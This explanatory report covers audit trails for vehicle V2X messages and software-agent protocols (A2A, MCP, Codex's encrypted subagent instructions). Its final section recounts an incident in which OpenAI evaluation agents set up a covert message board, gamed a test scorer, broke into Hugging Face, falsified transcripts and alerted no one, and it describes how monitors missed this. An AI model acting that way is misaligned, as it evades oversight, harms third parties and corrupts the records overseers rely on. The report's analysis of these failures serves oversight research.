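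They give two purposes for identifying a car in this way, investigating misbehaviour and revoking devices, and do not include crash reconstruction. They also recommend that the pseudonym certificate authority and the linkage authorities log every request for linkage information, and that someone audit those logs regularly. The design therefore calls for an audit trail of the people who look up cars, but not of the cars themselves.

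*Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* (2017) describes two other designs. In one, several trusted parties must cooperate to reveal a vehicle's identity before anyone can revoke its credentials. The other, PUCA, has no means of revocation.

### What crash recorders keep

An event data recorder stores a few seconds of a car's own data around a crash. UN Regulation No. 160 sets the requirements, and Bauder and colleagues report that every new vehicle model in Europe has needed a recorder since mid-2022. Twice a second, for up to five seconds before the crash, the recorder saves speed, throttle, engine revolutions, braking, anti-lock activity, stability control and steering. It does not save the car's position or orientation, and the list of saved data includes no messages from other cars.

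UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a second recorder, which logs events such as the lane-keeping system switching on or off, a request for the driver to take over, or an emergency manoeuvre. These records help establish whether the driver or the system was in control. The regulation does not require the recorder to log received messages.

If a car brakes because of a false message, the crash recorder would show the braking and the automated-driving log might show an emergency manoeuvre, but the message that caused both could be missing. Brecht and colleagues judged that attacks on the credential system posed no direct risk to life because they assumed messages would only trigger warnings to drivers. That assumption fails once a car acts on messages by itself.

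### Privacy against audit

Bauder and colleagues argue for storing messages. The CAM includes the car's position and orientation, which crash recorders don't save, and cars sent it more than twice a second on average in every setting they tested, from motorways to parking spaces. At 100 km/h, a recorder that saves twice a second has one reading every 14 metres, while CAMs sent at the average rate for rural roads would provide one roughly every 6 metres. Rural roads accounted for 21 per cent of accidents in Germany in 2021 but almost 60 per cent of fatal ones.

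The US digital rights group CDT (2017) objected that anyone determined to track vehicles on a large scale could easily get around the protections then proposed in the US. It expected companies, governments and criminals to use cheap real-time tracking for purposes including repossession, blackmail, divorce disputes, burglary and stalking.

The measurements from Ingolstadt support part of that objection. The Volkswagens kept the same pseudonym for between 17.5 and 28.5 minutes, over 12 to 28 kilometres. The Car 2 Car Communication Consortium, an industry group, recommends a change every 800 metres or every two to six minutes, but Bauder and colleagues found no binding requirement in ETSI's standards. Anyone with enough receivers could have followed one of these cars across several towns without help from any authority. More frequent changes would not fully prevent tracking, since Brecht and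 colleagues concede that an eavesdropper who records all of a car's messages can reconstruct its path from the positions alone.

The two sides disagree less about crashes than they seem to. A car surrounded by 99 others, each sending ten 300-byte messages a second, receives about 1.5 megabytes in five seconds. It could keep overwriting a short buffer and save it only after a crash, which would give investigators the relevant messages without creating a history of anyone's journeys. They would rarely need to identify the car behind a pseudonym, because the damaged cars are at the scene and the positions in the messages show which car sent which message. It would be harder to identify a car that sent a false message, caused a crash and drove on. Only then would investigators need the separate authorities to cooperate, and the US design has no procedure for that purpose.

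A buffer would still contain the movements of uninvolved drivers, so legislators would have to decide who may read it. It would also be useless for studying how a whole stretch of traffic behaved, which requires continuous recording. The US Department of Transportation recorded continuously in a field trial and published all the safety messages it collected in the dataset *Advanced Messaging Concept Development Basic Safety Message*. Extra columns give the sender, time and means of transmission so that users can follow each message through the system. Such a log is therefore technically feasible, but making one for ordinary drivers would remove the anonymity that the pseudonyms are meant to provide.

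### Reporting a false message

Because a signature can't show that a message is true, receiving cars have to judge its plausibility. The European rules for reporting suspicious messages are in ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026). It defines misbehaviour broadly enough to include honest faults as well as attacks, and sorts the checks by what the car compares a message with:

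| Class | The car compares the message with | Example of a suspicious result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plausible limits | The speed is too high for that type of vehicle |
| 2 | Earlier messages of the same type from the same sender | The position changes in a way that doesn't fit the speed |
| 3 | Maps and other local knowledge | The car appears to be inside a building |
| 4 | The receiver's own sensors | Radar shows the sender somewhere else |
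| 5 | Other senders, or other types of message | Two cars claim the same place |

A report must include the original suspicious message, with its certificate, and identify the checks it failed. Class 2 and class 5 reports need at least two messages. For classes 3 and 4, the report may also need the map reference or sensor readings. This is good evidence by the standards of machine logs, because the authority can verify the signature and repeat many of the checks instead of relying on the reporter's verdict. But if two cars in a class 5 report claim the same place, their messages alone don't show which claim is false.

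The reporting car signs the report with its own pseudonym certificate and encrypts it for the misbehaviour authority. ETSI requires that the authority be unable to link the short-term and long-term identities of either car. The same specification defines upload addresses for reports that are signed but not encrypted and for reports that are neither, so an auditor should check which kind an operator accepts.

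ETSI lets whoever builds the system set the criteria for when a car sends a report. The car may delete old reports when storage runs short, and it uploads the rest when it has a connection, perhaps at a charging point or a garage. The authority then decides whether misbehaviour took place and how to respond, for example by revoking the certificates. The reports are therefore a poor basis for estimating how common false messages are, because they depend on each manufacturer's thresholds and on which reports the cars deleted.

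In the US, SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) specifies a similar format. ETSI's specification incorporates the SAE module for reporting Basic Safety Messages, so the two systems share some data structures.

### Testing the detectors

Researchers mostly test misbehaviour detectors on simulated traffic, because a simulation provides each car's true position, which lets them check whether a detector was right. Many use the VeReMi family of datasets, whose growth *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) outlines. The original VeReMi contains five attacks that falsify the position in Basic Safety Messages. VeReMi NextGen has 15 attacks on Cooperative Awareness Messages, several driver profiles, urban and motorway traffic, and fixed data splits for comparing detectors fairly.

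An intermediate version, the VeReMi Extension, has 19 attacks at different traffic densities and times of day, with realistic sensor errors. *FAST-IDS* (2025) used it to evaluate a two-stage detector for roadside units. The researchers compressed the model to make it run quickly, and used generative AI to catch attacks that were not in the training data. Such a model learns to reconstruct normal traffic, and a message it reconstructs badly is suspect.

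*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) tests detection on five kinds of misbehaviour from VeReMi. In three, the sender broadcasts a false position that is constant, random on each transmission, or shifted from the true one by a fixed amount. In the fourth, it broadcasts random speeds, and in the fifth, it sends correct data late.

These attacks should differ widely in how hard they are to detect. A car that reports random positions sends contradictory messages within a second, so a class 2 check should catch it. A position reported with a fixed offset moves exactly as a real car would, so the receiver needs a map, a radar reading or a second witness to notice the error. In an example from Brecht and colleagues, a car reports its position three metres to one side, which could trigger collision warnings for oncoming drivers. An average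 detection rate across all attacks would hide these differences.

False alarms may matter more than missed attacks, because each one counts against an honest driver. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of false messages and wrongly flags one honest message in 1,000. If one car in 100 sends false messages, about 91 per cent of the detector's alarms are correct. If one car in 10,000 does, which seems closer to ordinary traffic, about 9 per cent are correct. Waiting for reports from several cars would remove many random errors, but not errors that all the cars share. For example, if a new road is missing from every car's map, each car on it will report the others as off the road.

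The datasets also make detectors look better in some ways than they would on the road. The VeReMi Extension includes each sender's vehicle number alongside its pseudonym. A detector could use this number to follow a car through a change of pseudonym, but the credential system is designed to hide that information from real receivers. VeReMi NextGen adds its attacks to messages after the simulation has finished, so no simulated car brakes or swerves in response. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* similarly criticizes F2MD, the simulation framework behind the VeReMi Extension, for evaluating detection and reporting but not how vehicles move. An auditor explaining a crash needs to know both whether a detector flagged the message and what the car did next.

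### Deployment and regulation in 2026

Volkswagen has sold cars that send CAMs in Europe since 2019, so the European messages are in everyday use. Misbehaviour reporting is less settled. ETSI revised its detailed specification for the reports in January 2026. But ETSI notes that the EU's certificate policy, which governs the authorities that issue certificates, leaves its requirements for the reporting system to a future release. A manufacturer can therefore follow the specification before the policy requires a system to receive the reports.

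NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, proposed in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017) that all new light vehicles should have to exchange safety messages in a standard format. It withdrew the proposal in November 2023. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2023) counts 492 comments on the proposal and discusses doubts about the viability of the short-range radio technology it relied on. The withdrawal left carmakers free to decide whether to install the equipment, so an investigator at a US crash can't assume that either car was sending messages or that anyone recorded them.

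## What messaging standards for software agents leave to the operator

A car's safety message is a short list of numbers with fixed meanings. Software agents mostly write to each other in ordinary sentences, so an auditor can usually read their messages, but those messages can contain almost any request. Two open standards cover much of this traffic. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. Both define what a message looks like in transit, but they leave it almost entirely to the operator to decide whether to keep copies, for how long and with what protection.

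### How one agent gives another a task

Google launched A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, that June. The protocol gives agents from different companies a common way to ask each other for work. Suppose a warehouse needs a new drive motor for robot 12, and its purchasing agent contacts a parts supplier's agent:

1. The purchasing agent reads the supplier's agent card, a file that lists the agent's name, skills, web address and accepted login methods.
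2. It sends a message with its own identifier, such as "Deliver one drive motor by Friday". A message can contain text, files or structured data.
3. The supplier's agent opens a task, assigns it an identifier and reports each change of status, for example from "working" to "input required" if it needs an answer.
4. It delivers the result as an artifact, such as an order confirmation, and marks the task as completed.

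The supplier's agent must check the caller's credentials on every request. The credentials travel in the header of the web request, not in the A2A message, so an auditor with only the messages can't confirm who was logged in. The supplier decides what each caller may do. If its agent needs more authority partway through a task, it can pause and ask for it, but the new credentials usually arrive by another route, which needs its own log.

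A supplier can sign its agent card so that others can verify who published it, but that signature doesn't cover the messages that follow. The encrypted web connection protects those messages in transit but leaves no signature on the stored copies, so either company could later edit its own copies. A2A also doesn't guarantee a full record, because an agent may leave transient messages out of the history it keeps for a task.

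Version 1.0 of the protocol complicates searches of old logs. *A2A v1.0*, a September 2026 developer guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, explains that the new version dropped the field that named each object's type, so programs now infer the type from which other fields are present. Status values also changed, for example from "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING". A search for the old value would miss every task under the new version, and a fleet partway through the change could produce both values. An operator should therefore store the protocol version with each entry and keep the original message as well as any cleaned-up copy.

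### The case for and against private workings

A2A is designed to let agents cooperate through the skills they declare and the messages they exchange, without sharing their plans, reasoning, memory or tools.

Companies have good reasons to keep their agents' internal workings private. The supplier's instructions to its agent may contain pricing rules that a competitor would like to see, and the agent's memory may contain other customers' orders. Keeping these workings private also lets the supplier replace its language model without customers having to change anything. If a standard forced vendors to expose their agents' reasoning, probably few would adopt it, and auditors would then lose the common message format too.

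Whoever investigates a failure has to work with incomplete records. If the motor arrives late, the warehouse has only its own request and a series of status reports, which don't show whether the supplier's agent misread the date, had no stock, or gave the job to an unreliable courier. Under A2A, the supplier's agent doesn't have to disclose that it delegated part of the task.

Privacy is much easier to justify for reasoning than for delegation. A supplier can keep its reasoning and prices private and still disclose that it hired a courier and what it asked the courier to do. The courier has already seen that instruction, so it is hardly a trade secret, and an investigator needs it more than anything else the supplier has.

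### Tools and the Model Context Protocol

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and in December 2025 gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is also part of the Linux Foundation. In the motor example, the supplier's agent might use MCP to look up its stock. The agent's software sends a tool's name and inputs to a server, which runs the tool and returns the result. Each request has an identifier that the response repeats, so an auditor can pair them. But the identifiers are unique only within a session, so an auditor whose log lacks session details could pair a request with the wrong response.

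The November 2025 version of MCP forbids a server from using the access token it received from a client to call another service. This helps auditors because the other service's log would otherwise make the call appear to come directly from the client and would omit the server.

| | A2A | MCP, November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Identifiers for tasks and messages; a check of the caller's credentials | An identifier for each request; no reuse of a client's token with other services |
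| Recommended | Shared trace identifiers; logs of important events, such as the creation of a task | A log of tool use, kept by the client for audit |
| Optional | A signature on the agent card | Log messages from server to client |
| Left to the operator | How long to keep records; protection against edits; a record of the agent's internal steps | How long to keep records; protection against edits; the reason for a tool call |

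A2A's logging recommendations are part of its guidance for enterprises, so a product can follow the protocol and ignore them. MCP's log messages are mainly for debugging, and the server chooses what to put in them, so they are useful alongside the client's own log but a poor replacement for it.

### What an audit needs in addition

The World Wide Web Consortium's Trace Context standard lets several companies share one trace. The first system creates a 32-character trace identifier and sends it with its request. Each later system passes it on, together with a shorter identifier for the step that made the next request. If a courier's log contains the identifier of a preceding step that appears in nobody's records, the record of that step is missing. As with VDA 5050's message counter, this check cannot reveal that the last record is missing.

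Engineers mostly use tracing to find slow or faulty software, and a sample is enough for that, so many systems keep only a fraction of their traces. An operator who keeps one in 100 has a 1 per cent chance of having the trace needed to settle a dispute, unless the system also saves traces with errors. The trace of a task that went wrong because of a bad instruction may contain no error. Companies may also start a new trace at the boundary of their own systems, for security or privacy, which breaks the link between the two traces unless they record both identifiers.

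OpenTelemetry has conventions for AI agents as well as for messaging. The agent conventions give standard names to operations, such as invoking an agent or executing a tool, and to details such as the agent, the model and the conversation. By default they leave out the text of messages, which can be long and may contain personal data, so an operator who doesn't change the settings will get mostly metadata.

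None of this establishes whether an agent had the authority to do what it did. For that, operators can use OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a standard published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in 2020. It lets one party exchange an access token for a new one that names both the person the work is done for and the agent now acting. The new token can also include a nested record of earlier agents in the chain. The receiving system must base its decision only on the current agent and the token's main contents, but auditors can still use the earlier names. A related IETF standard, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a token contain specific limits, such as a maximum payment.

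### A motor ordered through three companies

Suppose a manager at the warehouse, company A, approves up to €900 for the motor, including delivery. A's agent passes the order and the limit to the supplier's agent at company B. B's agent reserves a motor for €700 and asks a courier's agent at company C to deliver it by Friday morning, but leaves out that only €200 remains for delivery. C's agent books a special van for €400, and the invoice comes to €1,100.

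Each company logs the time, the caller's identity, the task and message identifiers, the full text of every message it sends or receives, and each change of status. Their logs also contain:

| Company | Other fields in its log | What it can reconstruct alone | What it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the warehouse | The manager's approval and limit; the final invoice | B received the limit and exceeded it | What B asked C to do |
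| B, the supplier | The stock lookup; the motor's price; C's confirmation | A set a limit, and B didn't pass it on | Whether a person at A approved the order; why C chose a van |
| C, the courier | The available vehicles and prices; the van booking | B asked for a delivery by Friday morning and set no limit | That A had set a limit |

Only B can connect A's order to B's booking with C. In A2A, the agent that does the work assigns the task identifier, so B's agent assigned one to the order and C's agent assigned an unrelated one to the booking. If A gave C the order's identifier, C would find no match. C has A's delivery address, but that may not be enough to find the right booking if A receives several parcels a day.

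B is also the company at fault, and it could add "maximum €200" to its stored copy of the message to C. C's copy would then differ, but if neither copy is signed, an outsider has no technical reason to trust one over the other. If B's agent had to sign each message it sent, C could prove what it received. A shared trace identifier would let A and C find each other's records without B's help, as long as B passed the identifier on.

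The overspending was also preventable. If the token that B gave C had contained the €200 limit, C's system could have refused to book the van. But B's agent would have had to set that limit, and it left the limit out of its message. It would be safer for B's software, not its language model, to calculate what remains of A's limit and put that amount in the token.

### Measuring whether a record is good enough

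Nian and colleagues propose measures for each of their five conditions for a defensible audit:

| Condition | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of required fields that survive for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | Share of the phases of a run that the record covers; amount missing |
| Policy checkability | Share of rules that an auditor can decide from the record; time from violation to verdict |
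| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a full chain of responsibility; average length of chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Level of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify it |

The order for the motor involves five relevant actions: the manager's approval, A's order to B, the reservation of the motor, B's order to C, and the booking of the van. A's log covers two of them (40 per cent), B's covers three (60 per cent) and C's covers two (40 per cent). A's and C's logs together cover every action except the reservation, which isn't needed to work out who dropped the limit. The percentage of actions covered can therefore mislead, because the actions don't all matter equally.

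The example also supports their decision to separate policy checkability from responsibility attribution. A's own log contains the €900 limit and the invoice, which is enough to show that someone broke the rule but not whether B or C was to blame. Nian and colleagues give a similar case in which a log records an agent's call to an outside service but not the agent that ordered the work.

They rank the protection of evidence in four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, a hash links each entry to the one before it, so changing an entry breaks the links after it. At level 3, the system also signs entries or batches, and an outsider can verify them without trusting that system. Most tools fall far short of level 3. Of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed, only two had tamper-evident or cryptographically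 protected records.

Nian and colleagues call a system auditable if it reaches a minimum score on the main measures. They leave the minimum to each deployment. This is sensible, since a payment system needs better records than a program that sorts photographs, but it also lets an operator choose a low minimum. They propose that developers publish an "Auditability Card" for each agent system, which would at least let customers compare what different operators consider sufficient. Another unsolved problem is that an auditor who finds no entry for a human review in B's log can't tell whether nobody reviewed the order or nobody recorded the review. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary.

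They also scanned six prominent open-source agent projects and counted 617 security findings, which they take as a sign that many projects lack even the basic security that trustworthy records depend on. The count is indirect evidence about logging, since larger projects would produce more findings and a secure program can still keep poor records.

### Encrypted instructions in Codex

Company B could read what its own agent had asked the courier to do. Many users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, no longer can do the same with their agents. Codex runs on the developer's computer and uses OpenAI's models over the internet. For a large job, a main agent can delegate parts of the work to subagents. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI merged a change that encrypts the main agent's instructions to its subagents. *The Encrypted Delegation Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the change reached users three days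 later, in version 0.138.0.

*Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026) explains how the new system works:

1. The main agent's model, on OpenAI's servers, writes a task for a subagent.
2. OpenAI's servers encrypt the text and send the result to Codex on the developer's computer.
3. Codex stores the encrypted text and sends it back unchanged when it starts the subagent.
4. OpenAI's servers decrypt it and give the subagent the readable task.

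OpenAI can therefore read the instruction, but the developer can't. Codex never has the key, so no setting in the open-source program could reveal the text. Where the local log used to contain a sentence such as "Review the authentication changes and report regressions," it now contains a string of meaningless characters. The encryption also covers follow-up tasks and messages to agents that are already running.

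#### What users can still see

Developers can still read the subagent's commands, their output, the files it changed and its final result. OpenAI also provides a command for switching to a subagent's thread and inspecting it. Much of the record is therefore intact, but it no longer links one agent's decision to another's action. If a subagent deletes the wrong file, the developer can see the deletion but cannot tell whether the main agent ordered it or the subagent misunderstood a sensible instruction.

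OpenAI offers a similar feature to companies that build their own software on its models. According to the November 2026 version of OpenAI's guide, an application can log the sender, the recipient, the type of action, the name of the task and how much of the earlier conversation the main agent shared. It also receives the subagents' tool calls and text output. The instruction itself is encrypted, as are the messages that agents send each other, including those from a subagent back to the main agent. Summaries of the models' reasoning, which might have helped an operator infer the instruction, are unavailable when the feature is on.

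The guide sets no fixed limit on how many subagents a run may create or how deeply they may be nested. With one subagent, a developer can often guess its instruction from the task's name and the commands that followed. Guessing gets harder when a subagent has its own subagents, because an error may have entered at any layer.

OpenAI already encrypted models' reasoning and the compressed summaries of long conversations. *Codex Is Still Open Source* argues that instructions are different, because reasoning stays with the model that produced it while an instruction directs another agent's work. The same distinction separates the strong argument for privacy in A2A from the weak one. It matters more here because both agents work for the same customer, on that customer's files.

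#### Which models, and why

The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that the larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, always encrypted these instructions, while the smallest, Luna, still sent them in readable form. For a time, GPT-5.5 users couldn't turn encryption off either, but OpenAI apparently reversed this. Vaughan adds that, for Sol and Terra, Codex ignored the setting that should have disabled the new system. The models that developers were most likely to choose for complicated delegation therefore left the poorest record of it. Several developers also reported that subagents failed to start because OpenAI's servers could not decrypt the task.

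OpenAI has not explained the change. The Decoder considers two motives plausible. One is to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the output of a stronger one. Good instructions to subagents would be valuable training material. The other is privacy. OpenAI already encrypts some intermediate data so that it can pass between requests without OpenAI keeping readable copies on its servers. Users on Hacker News also suggested that OpenAI wanted to protect its prompts or hinder unauthorised resellers.

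Preventing distillation explains the change better than protecting privacy does. To prevent distillation, OpenAI would have to keep the readable instructions from customers, since any of them might be collecting the text for a competitor. Privacy is a reason for OpenAI not to store those instructions, but not a reason to withhold them from the customer, whose computer already holds the code and the commands. This is only an inference from the design, and both motives may have played a part.

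#### The request for a readable copy

On 13 June, Ignat Remizov objected in *Regression*, an issue on the code-hosting site GitHub, that the change had removed the readable audit trail. Vaughan (2026) identifies him as chief technology officer of a payment service and reports his proposal that Codex keep sending the encrypted instruction to the subagent but also store a readable copy of up to 8 kibibytes (roughly 8,000 characters of English) on the developer's computer. Remizov wrote a working version with three modes, which Vaughan lists as encrypted only, encrypted with a readable audit copy, and plain text.

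The proposal would restore most of what developers lost, but the log could still be inaccurate. In the design Vaughan describes, the main agent's model supplies the readable copy as a field separate from the encrypted instruction. Codex can reject an empty copy, but it can't decrypt the instruction to check that the two match. A model that summarised carelessly or deceptively could put a harmless sentence in the log and send the subagent something else. OpenAI's servers could solve this by producing the copy from the text they encrypt, or by sending a hash of that text for Codex to compare with the copy. Either way, the developer would still have to trust OpenAI's servers, as every user of its models already does.

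A readable copy would also defeat the purpose of the encryption if OpenAI's aim is to stop distillation. OpenAI could compromise by offering copies only to business customers who agree not to train models on them. Those customers are also the most likely to face an audit.

Vaughan quotes OpenAI's reply to the news site InfoWorld that the protocol "remains under development". OpenAI's Codex manual uses the label "Under development" for features that are "Not ready for use", which would be an odd description of something that Sol and Terra users couldn't switch off. On 27 July, the GitHub issue was still open without an official response. OpenAI's November guide, which covers its programming interface and not Codex, still describes encrypted messages between agents and mentions no readable copy.

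#### Working around the gap

Operators who need a record have a few imperfect options. Vaughan suggests using Luna for work that someone may have to audit, though it is less capable. He also suggests telling the main agent to write a one-line summary of each task to a file before delegating it. The model may fail to write the summary, and nobody can compare the summary with the real instruction, which is also a weakness of Remizov's readable copy.

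A commenter on Hacker News proposed a more reliable method, which is to give the model a custom tool for starting subagents. According to OpenAI's guide, an application must run its own custom tools, so it receives their inputs in readable form. Here the input would be the instruction to the subagent. The operator's software could log that instruction and pass it on unchanged, so the record would match what the subagent received. Companies that build on OpenAI's programming interface can do this today, because the built-in multi-agent feature is off unless they enable it, but they have to write and maintain the delegation software themselves.

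## Two incidents in which agents wrote to each other without permission

Developers who use Codex can't read the instructions one agent gives another, but in two incidents in 2026, the messages between OpenAI's agents were readable from the start. The agents left tens of thousands of messages in a store on the company's own network and thousands more on a public website. More than two months still passed before OpenAI understood the traffic in its own store, and the public learned about the website only because outside researchers went looking.

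### How isolated agents found each other

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have isolated it from the internet and other agents. The agents could install ordinary software from Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that they all shared. Artifactory did not hide one user's activity from another, so agents noticed traces of each other there and began to leave notes, which turned the store into an unapproved communication channel.

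Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI states that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent). Those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones that agents discussed on the board. Agents that could not solve a task looked for another way to pass, and most of the larger projects on the board aimed to trick the scorer, the program that marks the answers. The agents assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had found an answer. Hundreds of them spent days trying to get around this check, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had not set one up.

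They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer. Between 10 and 13 July, they reached its internal data by using login credentials that other people had left exposed online and by exploiting flaws in its systems. The attack seems to have spread quickly through the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 per cent joined in.

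Many agents acknowledged in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person and found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job, and others that they had no way to do it. An operator therefore can't rely on the agents in a fleet to report each other, particularly if the operator gives them no way to do so.

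### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI's report makes it possible to compare what the agents were doing with what its staff knew:

| Date in 2026 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One posts the first message, a request for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Some reach the internet through the store | Around this date, an internal team sees board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Some scan the internal network | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run and its message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
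| 4–5 July | Heavy traffic makes the store unavailable | Responders discover that agents have gained administrator access, and take the store offline |
| 6–7 July | | OpenAI brings a clean store online and resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Some start a new board | |
| 11–13 July | Hundreds take part in the attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off their access on the 13th |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face discloses a break-in; OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
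| 19 July | Some break into more of OpenAI's systems | An alert arrives at 12:03 UTC, and responders begin to stop the runs at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connects its own incident to Hugging Face's, then discloses it |

The runs therefore continued for 68 days after the first message, apart from the pause in early July. All three alerts came from side effects of the agents' work: a network scan, an outage and unusual account activity. None came from the messages, although the new board had more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

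OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations partly by luck. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in. Its investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's package store and the same outside account. The stolen credentials linked the two investigations as a shared trace identifier would have, but investigators can't count on an intruder to leave such a link.

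### Why the early signs did not stop the runs

OpenAI doesn't say why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June. One likely reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so a network scan during one is weak evidence that something has gone wrong. The message board was much stronger evidence, because the agents were working on separate tasks and had no legitimate reason to be in contact. To notice this, someone had to ask what the test was meant to involve, not just whether the activity came from a test.

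OpenAI states that, when it repaired the store in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Other staff had seen activity on the board in late May and again on 27 June. OpenAI says that such behaviour does not always fit neatly into its categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take expertise from several teams. It concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

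In July, responders treated the problem as a break-in. They removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the vulnerable parts of the store and reported the flaw to its maker. These steps were sensible, but they did not change the agents' tendency to look for each other. The research model behind most of the later activity had trained while the old board was available. Its agents started a new board about 19 hours after the first run in the investigators' data began.

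OpenAI had programs that monitored chains of thought, but it had mostly used them on coding agents inside the company, not on research runs. It has since extended them to training and evaluation and added rules for alerting staff and pausing runs. OpenAI says the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents described their plans openly. But OpenAI made this judgement with hindsight, and its report doesn't give the number of false alarms the system would produce across all its runs.

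### What the agents wrote

Counting the stored entries gives a misleading picture of the traffic. About 87 per cent of them were fragments of files, because agents had to split a file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. Wijk and colleagues reassembled the fragments they could and sorted the other messages by the words at the start of each one:

| Type, 7–13 July | Number | Share of non-file messages |
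|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination, such as claiming or halting a job | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automated logs | 3,115 | 4% |
| Files | 5,161 | – |

Another 75,169 entries fitted none of these types, and most of them were probably stray file fragments.

The messages used English words in a dense shorthand. The one that started the main board read "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agents put "zz" at the front so that messages would appear first in a list sorted in reverse alphabetical order. "PHASEONE" refers to the program the agent had to attack, and "ARV010841" refers to the flaw it had to use. "NO_CONSUMER" means that no other part of the program used the flawed output, which made the task impossible. A reader without this background could tell that an agent wanted help, but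 not what it needed help with.

Other agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because the agents ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. The length limit on entries probably also encouraged abbreviation. The investigators could interpret many of the messages once they had the senders' transcripts, but an auditor with only the board would have struggled.

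The agents on the board also formed a hierarchy that no operator had designed. One agent with a large computing budget sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. Nine of 30 randomly sampled runs had received assignments that traced back to this agent. Agents tried to stop each other from interfering with shared work by using words such as "HOLD" and "VETO", with mixed success. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. An auditor trying to establish who was responsible for an action on the board would have to follow a chain of requests between agents that OpenAI had never assigned to work together.

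Some of their conventions resembled those of ordinary messaging systems. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox, but it received no messages. About five hours later, another agent created one, apparently independently, because the main list had grown too long. Other agents copied this second agent, and mailboxes eventually accounted for 19,504 messages.

Agents began signing their messages on 13 July, after one reported that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted response. Nineteen agents published keys that morning and sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. A2A doesn't require this protection of the companies that use it. The signatures showed when two messages came from the holder of the same key, but they didn't connect that key to a particular run in OpenAI's records. At least one agent also appears to have acted on a signed message without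 checking the signature.

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. A person who checked the board once a day would have found an established community and far more text than anyone could read in a shift.

### How METR and Redwood Research reconstructed the traffic

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Over three visits to OpenAI, they reconstructed the incident in these steps:

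1. OpenAI copied the part of the store that contained the main board, about 20 million entries.
2. The investigators worked with the 1.2 million entries that began with "zz". With an OpenAI researcher's help, they checked the other 18.8 million and concluded that these did not look like deliberate messages.
3. They reassembled about 6,000 files and identified about 63,000 other messages.
4. OpenAI searched its transcripts for references to the board. Together with an earlier batch, this produced about 1,300 transcripts with their chains of thought.
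5. The investigators matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them.
6. AI agents searched the material for patterns, and the investigators checked selected passages themselves.

An earlier selection of transcripts had nearly misled the investigators. On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To test this set, they drew 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the senders of only three. OpenAI later found the senders of six, and its own larger test suggested that the set covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. OpenAI then made the broader search, and the investigators learned from those results that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which the earlier set had not shown them.

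Wijk and colleagues repeated the test on the full set with another 100 messages. An AI analyst traced 93 of them to the exact action that wrote each one. For six more, it found the likely agent or its script but not the action, and it couldn't trace the last one. If the analyst made no mistakes, the share of messages in the full set that it could trace to an exact action was probably between 86 and 97 per cent. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, but that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 per cent of it because many had gaps.

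This test is useful because it compares two records that OpenAI's systems produced separately, much as an auditor might compare a robot's log with the broker's. It can't detect messages that agents posted somewhere else, because the sample could not include them. OpenAI estimates that the main board contained at least 95 per cent of the unapproved communication that went through the package store. The investigators' understanding was consistent with this estimate, but they did not examine it carefully. They also found agents exchanging files through outside services.

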